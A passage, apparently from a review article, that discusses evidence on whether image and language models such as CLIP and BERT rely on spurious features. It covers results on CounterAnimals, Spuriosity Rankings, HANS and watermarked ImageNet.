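Accuracy falls for both kinds of bird when the background does not match, so a general preference for one answer cannot explain the drop. The paper also reports that a related model, trained on only 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the background.

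Researchers disagree about the evidence from CounterAnimals, a set of photographs of animals against common and less common backgrounds. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model tested loses more than five points on the less common backgrounds. But for some models the drop stays almost the same, at about 6 or 10 points, after applying a method that isolates the animal from its background, so the background cannot be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. Natural photographs rarely differ in only one respect, so a drop on such a test is weaker evidence of reliance on a spurious feature than a drop on HANS.

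Scale seems to help with some shortcuts. *From What to How* (2025) finds CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than simple classifiers trained on fixed image features, and larger versions of CLIP more robust than smaller ones. But CLIP did much worse when an image contained misleading text. How people adapt the model matters too. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tested 89 models on images with many and few of the spurious cues typical of their class, and scored each model by its accuracy on images with few cues, relative to what its accuracy on images with many would predict. CLIP's score dropped significantly when it was given a new output layer trained on ImageNet. The rest of the network was frozen, so the new layer must have caused the drop, as in Deng and colleagues' experiment on CelebA.

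Gains on a single-cue test often do not carry over to other data. JTT raised BERT's score on HANS by almost six points but lowered its accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 75.4%. Deng and colleagues added artificial watermarks to ImageNet training images and trained one network normally and one with BFR. On a test with watermarks, the normal network scored 52.6% and the BFR network 75.6%. Both scored 76.0% on clean images, and their accuracy differed by less than two points on four other shifted datasets.
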